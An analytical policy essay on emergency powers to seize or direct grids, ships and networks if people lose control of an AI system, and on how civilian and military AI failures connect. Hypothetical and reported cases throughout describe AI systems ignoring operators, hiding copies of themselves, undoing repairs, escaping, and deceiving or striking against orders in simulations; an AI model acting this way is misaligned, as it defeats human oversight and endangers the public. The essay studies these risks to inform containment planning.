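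The law on ships is clearer. After a presidential proclamation, the transportation secretary can requisition any ship that American citizens own, even if it sails under a foreign flag. The government took over almost the whole American ocean-going fleet in 1942. Requisition doesn't cover the crew, so the government would still have to persuade civilian mariners to sail.

### Britain and China

Britain has one broad emergency law, while the United States has many narrow ones. Under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, the British government can make temporary regulations when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, including through the loss of energy, communications or transport. It does not have to prove malice to make these regulations, which can authorise it to requisition property, with or without compensation, and to deploy the armed forces.

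Emergency regulations must be necessary and proportionate, and they cannot ban strikes or conscript people. They lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them, and last no more than 30 days unless ministers make new ones. The government did not use these powers even during the Covid-19 pandemic, when it relied on other laws.

Once China's legislature has decided to mobilise, the National Defence Mobilisation Law, in force since 2010, requires organisations and individuals to hand over civilian property that the state requisitions. The state compensates them for their losses. Officials can also assign most working-age adults to defence tasks. The law requires officials to survey in peacetime what they could call on, which should save time in a war.

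The Chinese government seldom needs an emergency law to direct the country's electricity companies, because it owns the largest ones and can quickly replace their managers. But if a grid's software stopped responding to commands, owning the grid would not fix it, so Chinese officials would face much the same technical problem as American officials.

### A grid that ignores its operators

Suppose an AI system that dispatches electricity across several American states stops accepting commands from its operators. It keeps sending instructions to power stations, and it has cut power to a port where an armoured brigade is loading its equipment. Nobody knows whether the cause is a fault, a hacker or the AI system itself.

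Grid operators could act without waiting for the federal government. Federal reliability rules require them to have plans for cutting off customers by hand in an emergency. Staff could telephone the power stations, tell them to ignore electronic instructions, and ask engineers to disconnect the AI system.

Federal orders could help with what came next.

| Order | Possible on day one? | Addressed to | What it could achieve |
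|---|---|---|---|
| Section 202(c) | Yes | Grid operator, power station owners and the port's utility | Make stations generate as staff direct by telephone, and send power to the port |
| Defense Production Act | Yes, if the act has not lapsed | Suppliers of diesel, generators and repair services | Put the port and the utility ahead of other customers |
| Section 215A | Only if the president finds a malicious act or another listed cause | Any owner or operator of important grid equipment | Require companies to disconnect the AI system |
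| Ship requisition | Yes, after a proclamation | Owner of an American ship | Provide a ship at another port that still has power |
| Section 706 | Unlikely for wired networks without a threat of war | Telecoms companies | Close a network the AI system is using |

The section 202(c) order would probably be the most useful. Normally, every power station in the region takes instructions from a single control room. If instructions telephoned from the control room contradicted those sent by its computer, a station manager might not know which to obey, and a federal order could settle the matter. It could also give the port a claim to scarce power it would otherwise lack. A failure that crossed state lines and stopped a military deployment would be much more likely to satisfy the appeals court than the planned closure of a coal plant.

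The order should name the power station owners as well as the grid operator, because the grid operator would have lost control of dispatch.

The amount of the grid that could return that day would depend on staff. Suppose the port's utility has 30 people who can work breakers by hand, and each substation needs one of them on each of three daily shifts. The utility can then run ten substations around the clock. That is enough to supply the port if the route from the nearest power station passes through eight substations, but if it passes through 20, the utility needs another 30 people. Neighbouring utilities might lend them, as they do after storms, but the government could not have new staff trained by that evening.

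Power alone might not get the port working normally, because the port's computers could have failed too. A computer failure would delay the brigade's containers more than its tanks.

### When the owner cannot obey

All these powers act on people, companies and property. The government can threaten a reluctant manager with prison, but the threat is useless if the manager is already trying to regain control and failing. The rules for priority orders allow for inability to comply, since a company that cannot deliver by the required date must reject the order and offer the earliest date it can meet.

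The coal plant orders show that a government can require a plant to stay available without getting any power from it. The orders typically require owners to "take all measures necessary" to keep a unit available, as quoted in Jones Day's *DOE Orders on Availability of Coal-Fired Power Plants Challenged in Court* (2026). Two of the ten units generated no electricity between the orders and March 2026, according to Giberson's *FPA Section 202(c) Unit Operations Tracker*, which he built with an AI tool from official emissions data. The grid may not have needed them, or they may have been unable to run.

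OpenAI's failed attempt to contain its agents in July 2026 is a closer comparison. A government order to contain them would have required the company to do what it believed it had already done.

A government order could still help after people lose control of the software, because they can still have control of the building, the breakers and the fuel. The government could order them to cut the AI system's network connection, send staff to substations and deliver diesel to the port first. An order could also protect companies that are afraid to act. A utility might hesitate to disconnect its AI system if doing so would cause a blackout and years of lawsuits, and a clear government instruction would make that decision easier.

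The reply is convincing as long as the utility can still run at least part of its grid by hand. Governments could ensure this by requiring utilities to practise manual operation before an emergency, which would probably help more than any new power to seize the utilities.

If the AI system ran in a commercial cloud, the cloud supplier might be better able to stop it than the utility, because the supplier could switch it off even if the utility's staff were locked out. Most suppliers would presumably do so when asked. If one refused, none of the five American powers would clearly let the government compel it in peacetime without proof of a malicious act, though Britain's broader law probably would.

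### Would officials do better than the operators?

Officials who took over a grid would know less about it than the people they replaced. Operators in a regional control room need to know details such as which old generator is slow to start and which line overheats in summer. An official who ordered power sent to a naval base during a blackout without knowing these details could overload a line and spread the blackout.

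The coal plant orders give some reason for concern. POWER reports that the grid operators had not asked for the department's help and had identified no reliability risks from the closures when they approved them. Campbell's owner says it has spent more than $300 million keeping the plant open. Five of the plants produced 65 per cent less electricity in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, which suggests the grid had little need for them.

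The department can reply that spare capacity is valuable even when it is idle, and PJM's repeated requests for help in 2026 show that some regions were short of power. But this dispute was about planning, and there were months to collect evidence. In a fast-moving AI failure, officials would have less time to find out that the operators were right.

Governments can reduce this risk by ordering a result and letting the operators decide how to achieve it, as the department did when it let PJM choose which generators to use. Even when Wilson took over the railways, he left most of their managers in place.

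### Civil liberties

Emergency powers can outlast the emergencies that justify them. Senator Phil Gramm called the Defense Production Act the "most powerful and potentially dangerous American law" (quoted in Schadlow, *Rebooting the Defense Production Act*). Grabow (2026) argues in *The Defense Production Act* that presidents of both parties have turned it into a general tool for intervening in the economy by stretching the meaning of national defence. In February 2026, when there had been no loss of control, the defence secretary threatened to use emergency powers against Anthropic over the terms of a contract.

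Closing a communications network would be a more serious intrusion than changing the order of a factory's work. It could stop a rogue AI system from spreading, but it would also prevent people from calling an ambulance, reporting the news or criticising the government. An AI emergency would be unusually easy to exaggerate, because few people outside the company and the government could check whether anyone had lost control of the system.

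Short time limits help only if officials cannot keep renewing the orders. The Campbell plant was due to close on 31 May 2025, and its seventh order of about 90 days will keep it open until February 2027. Courts can correct such abuses, but slowly. Michigan won its case nearly 16 months after the order it had challenged, when the plant was already under its sixth order. A 15-day order to disconnect an AI system or shut down a network would expire long before a court ruled on it.

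## Are civilian and military AI rival dangers or one connected danger?

Civilian and military AI dangers are connected wherever armed forces need a civilian service that AI runs. If people lost control of that AI, a country could lose military capability even while all its military AI worked properly. But researchers disagree mainly about which kind of failure is more likely or worse, and this connection does not resolve that disagreement.

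The rivalry claim is that the worst loss of control will come from either military or civilian AI, so governments should work out which and concentrate on it. Few authors say this outright, but more imply it by what they choose to study. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* criticizes AI safety researchers for writing mostly about a future superintelligence, and specialists in military ethics for writing mostly about physical weapons such as armed drones.

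### The case for putting military AI first

Unlike a utility's software, which may kill people if it goes wrong, some military software is meant to help choose whom to kill. In the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, American forces used Claude, running inside a targeting system called Maven, to generate and rank about 1,000 targets. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) report in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that Maven identified objects correctly 60 per cent of the time in a 2024 army evaluation, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Maven may have improved since, but the Pentagon has no independent way to measure this, and in 2025 it cut the staff of its main testing office by about half.

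Speed leaves people little time to catch a mistake. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged it a false alarm. The satellites had registered sunlight on clouds as missiles. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* asks whether military AI systems that control dangerous weapons would allow a person to disobey procedure as Petrov did. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) adds that when autonomous weapons on two sides react to each other, violence could escalate before anyone intervenes.

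Experiments with AI models in simulated crises give some support to these fears. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) reports an experiment in which three models played opposing leaders in a nuclear crisis. The models tried to deceive each other, and none ever chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw. They did sometimes reduce the level of violence, and they rarely launched an all-out nuclear attack. In an earlier test of 12 models, some launched simulated nuclear strikes against orders. But a model may take risks in a game that it would not take with real weapons, and nuclear-armed states have publicly indicated that they want to keep AI out of launch decisions.

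Secrecy and adversaries make military failures harder to contain. A rival cannot check whether a military AI system is under control. Arms inspectors could measure neutrons to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same, but nobody has a comparable test for an AI model. If the system attacked something by accident, its owners might be unable to explain the error or promise that it would not happen again, and the rival might retaliate. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2025) describes AI in nuclear command and communications as the most serious long-term risk of military AI.

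### The case for putting civilian AI first

The paper on military cyber agents compares a single rogue weapon to an industrial accident because the weapon could do terrible damage but would soon stop without fuel, ammunition and maintenance. An army's dependence on its suppliers therefore limits some military failures as well as causing others.

A civilian failure can affect far more people at once. *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that when AI is closely tied to essential infrastructure, a local fault can cause failures across services that previously had little connection. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, plans for "normal AI accidents", failures that societies should expect as a routine result of using AI. He wants households, companies and infrastructure operators, as well as governments, to prepare for them.

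Those who put civilian AI first also argue that it has weaker oversight than military AI. Players in RAND's exercises thought the US government had little ability to shut down robots, vehicles and industrial controls. Smith and colleagues report that the government would need help from their manufacturers, some of which are foreign. But if Kane and Chaudhry are right about the Pentagon's testing, military oversight is not obviously better, which makes weak oversight the least convincing reason to put civilian AI first.

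The known escapes of 2026 happened at civilian AI companies, and CNAS (2026), an American think tank, expects future failures to have far greater consequences as models become more capable. No comparable military incident is public, but this is poor evidence that military AI is safer, because the companies announced their failures and an army would probably keep its own secret. It is also hard to calculate a failure rate from the civilian incidents. Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that people had lumped together incidents with different causes.

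The case for worrying about military AI depends mainly on how bad a single failure could be, and the case for worrying about civilian AI on how many chances there are for a failure. Ranking the two dangers would require figures for both the severity of a failure and the number of chances for one in each domain, and nobody has them.

### The dependence argument

The argument that the two dangers are connected has five premises:

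1. Some military functions need electricity, computing, transport or software support from civilian companies.
2. Some of those companies give AI systems authority over the service, or will do so.
3. People can lose control of such a system.
4. The service can then stop, or go astray, for longer than the armed forces can manage without it.
5. None of this requires a military AI system to fail.

Conclusion: losing control of civilian AI can cost a country military capability while all its military AI works as intended.

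There is very good evidence that militaries depend on civilian companies. OpenAI's experience in July 2026 makes it reasonable to accept that people can lose control of AI agents, at least for a while. AI already has authority over some cloud services, though apparently not over circuit breakers or cranes.

The fourth premise, that a failure can outlast the military buffer, is the weakest. No publicly known AI failure has stopped a service for close to the one or two weeks that bases are supposed to last on their own. The premise is much more plausible for information about enemy positions, because it goes out of date quickly.

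All five premises must also be true of the same service, and no service clearly meets all five today. Unclassified military work on a commercial cloud is the most likely candidate, particularly if it needs constant updates.

If the argument is right, civilian and military AI are connected sources of military disaster. A government might still reasonably spend money on addressing one before the other.

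### An example with invented numbers

A simple calculation with invented numbers illustrates how much the connection could matter. *Dark Speculation* (2025) lists infrastructure failure, energy failure and military escalation as separate kinds of AI catastrophe, and notes that nobody knows how the losses from each would be distributed. In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) multiply one probability by the next, as this calculation does, to study how small wars might lead to large ones. They declined to apply the method to loss of control because the result would look more precise than the evidence allowed.

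Suppose that in any year there is a 2 per cent chance that people lose control of an important civilian AI system, and that one such failure in four outlasts the military's buffers. Suppose there is also a 0.5 per cent chance that they lose control of military AI, and that this always costs some military capability. If the failures are unrelated:

chance of loss through civilian AI = 0.02 × 0.25 = 0.005

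chance of loss by either route = 0.005 + 0.005 − (0.005 × 0.005) = 0.009975

The subtraction avoids double-counting years in which both happen. The country therefore has about a 1 per cent chance of losing military capability each year, and in half of those cases no military AI has failed. The share is this high, even though most civilian failures never reach the armed forces, because civilian failures are four times as common as military ones in the example.

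| Change | Yearly chance of losing military capability | Share of cases with no military AI failure |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00% | 50% |
| Halve the chance of losing control of civilian AI | 0.75% | 33% |
| Halve the chance that a civilian failure outlasts buffers | 0.75% | 33% |
| Halve the chance of losing control of military AI | 0.75% | 67% |
| Halve all three | 0.37% | 33% |

Halving any one of the three numbers removes a quarter of the risk, so a government using this example should start with whichever is cheapest to halve. Longer-lasting buffers may well be the cheapest option, since a defence ministry can buy fuel without first working out how to control AI. But buffers protect only the armed forces, while halving the chance of a civilian failure would also protect everyone else.

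The result also depends on the invented numbers being roughly the right size relative to one another. If only one civilian failure in 100 outlasted the buffers, the chance of losing capability through civilian AI would be 0.02 per cent a year. Military AI would then account for about 96 per cent of the risk, and anyone who concentrated on it would miss very little.

### What shared models change

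If civilian and military failures were unrelated, as the calculation assumes, people would lose control of both kinds of AI in the same year only once in 10,000 years. Shared models make this assumption doubtful. The War Department lists eight companies whose AI it will use on classified networks, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, which also sell to civilian customers.

Suppose a port and an army use the same model, and in one in ten of the years when civilian AI fails, military AI fails too. If the overall chance of a military AI failure stays at 0.5 per cent a year, both kinds of AI fail together once every 500 years, 20 times as often as before. The chance of losing military capability in a given year falls slightly, to 0.95 per cent, because more of the failures happen in the same year. But the years when both fail would be worse, because an army whose own AI had failed would also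 be short of power or transport, and its staff could not fall back on one kind of AI while repairing the other.

A shared model could also introduce faults that military AI would not otherwise have. If the joint failures were added to the original 0.5 per cent, the total risk would rise to about 1.15 per cent a year. Using several models limits how far one fault can spread, but each new model may add its own faults.

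The same problem crosses borders. *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026) recommends that the European Union reduce its dependence on the most advanced American models. A fault in one of those models could affect civilian services and armed forces in several allied countries at once, just when they need each other's help.

Civilian and military failures can be related even if the models are different. Kempkey and colleagues suggest that war could push governments to deploy AI before it is safe and to let it do the work of missing staff. They consider this plausible but speculative. A long blackout might have a similar effect if a headquarters whose staff could not get to work handed more decisions to the AI it still had running.

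Kempkey and colleagues also warn about adding up risks that share a cause. If one analyst counts a faulty model as a danger to the grid and another counts it as a danger to the army, adding their estimates counts the fault twice. But if a grid failure makes a military failure more likely, studying the two separately makes the total danger look smaller than it is.

### Counting the same failures in three ways

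*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* treats the first failure, its spread and the final harm as separate claims that each need evidence. Ranking the dangers of civilian and military AI by each of these may give different results.

In 10,000 years of the invented example, the country loses military capability about 100 times. Civilian AI starts 50 of these failures and military AI starts the other 50. Suppose that in 20 of the failures started by military AI, an army's cyber agent escapes and shuts down ports or power stations, and the outage disables the armed forces.

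| Way of counting | Civilian | Military | Which looks worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where people first lost control | 50 | 50 | Neither |
| Which systems carried the harm to the armed forces | 70 | 30 | Civilian |
| Where the damage fell | 70 | 100 | Military |

The last row adds up to more than 100 because some failures damage both civilian services and military capability. It also leaves out the 150 civilian failures that ended before the buffers ran out. With those included, failures damage civilian services 220 times and military capability 100 times, so civilian AI looks worse again.

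Two people who disagree about whether civilian or military AI is more dangerous may have the same failures in mind but be focusing on different parts of them. A regulator deciding which developers to inspect needs to know where control was first lost. A base commander cares more about how the failure reaches the base, because a generator helps during a blackout whether a utility's AI or an army's cyber agent caused it. A war planner may care only about which forces are unavailable.

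Counting failures also ignores how severe they are. If one of the 50 military failures started a nuclear war that killed 100 million people, it would kill 500 times as many people as 200 civilian failures that killed 1,000 each. This is the best reason to keep military AI at the top of the list even if civilian failures are much more common. But a civilian failure could also contribute to a nuclear war by disabling warning systems, and it would be hard to say afterwards which failure caused the war.

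### Do buffers break the chain?

A skeptic of the dependence argument could reply that militaries keep generators, fuel and spare parts for when civilian services fail. In the invented example, these backups work three times out of four. With enough of them, civilian AI failures would not spread to the military.

How much an extra week of fuel helps depends on how long failures last. Suppose half of them end in the first week, half of the rest in the second, and so on. If bases had two weeks of fuel, a quarter of failures would outlast it, as in the example. A third week of fuel would reduce that to an eighth. But if most failures that lasted beyond two weeks went on for months because the AI kept undoing repairs, the extra week would make little difference.

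Gruetzemacher separates accidental loss of control from the adversarial kind, in which an AI system works against the people trying to stop it. He expects an accidental failure to end when people break the connections that sustain it, which automatic cut-offs could do quickly. An adversarial system might hide copies of itself and return when the authorities relaxed. Buffers are therefore good protection against accidents, but much less certain protection against an AI system that resists, and they do little against misdirected supplies.

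### Is a disabled army less dangerous than a misdirected one?

One view is that a civilian failure that merely stops an army, for example by leaving its tanks without fuel, is less dangerous than a weapon that picks the wrong target and may kill people. In 2003, American Patriot air defence batteries working largely automatically shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq, killing three aircrew. Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026) warns that general-purpose AI models introduce new kinds of failure, and that some have lied to and schemed against their users.

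For a short outage in peacetime, that is surely right. But in a crisis, an army that cannot move may tempt an enemy to attack. Players in RAND's exercises worried about this and asked for ways to deter other states from exploiting the disruption. The danger would be greatest if an enemy knew about the outage, expected it to last and already had forces nearby.

The objection also leaves out that civilian failures can misdirect an army as well as disable it. A civilian supplier's systems can, for instance, send the army's ammunition to the wrong port. The objection is therefore a good reason to rank misdirection above disablement, whichever kind of AI causes it, but a weaker reason to rank military AI above civilian AI.

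### When military systems fail first

Civilians also depend on the armed forces. The US Space Force runs the GPS navigation satellites. Civilian ships and aircraft use their signals to find their position, and phone networks and power companies use them to keep precise time. If people lost control of an AI system that managed those satellites, the trouble would start in the military and spread to these civilian users.

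Military cyber agents, AI systems that would plan and carry out cyber operations without human direction, could do more direct harm. According to the paper on them, states would probably design such agents to threaten electricity, fuel and water because they expect this to give them leverage over an enemy. An escaped agent would not need fuel or ammunition, and it might copy itself to computers around the world. A podcast guest interviewed by Luisa Rodriguez similarly expected AI adoption to be fastest and most dangerous in cyberwarfare.

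There is no public evidence that anyone has deployed a fully autonomous agent of this kind. The paper describes running a large model across scattered computers as difficult but predicts that engineers will solve the problem within a few years. It recommends dividing infrastructure networks into separate parts and keeping manual controls for water and energy, which would help protect an army from a failure of civilian AI.

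The NotPetya cyberattack followed much of this route without any AI. It was apparently the work of Russian military hackers, and it crippled a civilian company that carries American military cargo, though nobody has shown that it delayed any of that cargo.

This reverse dependence counts against the idea that civilian AI is the real danger and military AI a distraction. It also counts against the opposite idea, because the damage from a military cyber agent would depend on how well civilian utilities had protected themselves.

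### Could a weakened military help contain the failure?

A government facing a runaway AI system might turn to its armed forces for engineers, transport and cyber specialists. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) argues that threats of punishment may have no effect on such a system, and that governments should prepare special teams and equipment. If the system had already cut the power to those teams' bases or blocked their supplies, the civilian failure would last longer and weaken the armed forces further.

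Gruetzemacher proposes that governments respond to a hostile AI system in stages, first isolating parts of networks, then shutting down networks and computing centres, and in the most extreme case shutting down power and industry. This last step would also cut off, deliberately, the services that armed forces need.

Suppose an AI failure blacks out a region for seven days, and officials then keep the power off for another ten while they remove every copy of the system. A base with two weeks of fuel would have no power for the last three days, although it could have coped with either outage alone. If officials restored the power early to help the base, the AI system might start again.

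The armed forces might not be needed much, because utility engineers and cloud companies know their own equipment and would do most of the disconnecting. Losing an armoured brigade for a month would hardly slow them down, but they might need military communications, because players in one RAND exercise expected a rogue AI system to have compromised much of the ordinary telephone and internet network.

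Backup power for a few bases and communications sites could help end a civilian failure as well as protect the armed forces from it. Gruetzemacher argues that officials will be more willing to order a drastic shutdown if they know society can survive it. They would probably hesitate less if they also knew the armed forces had enough fuel to last until the power came back.
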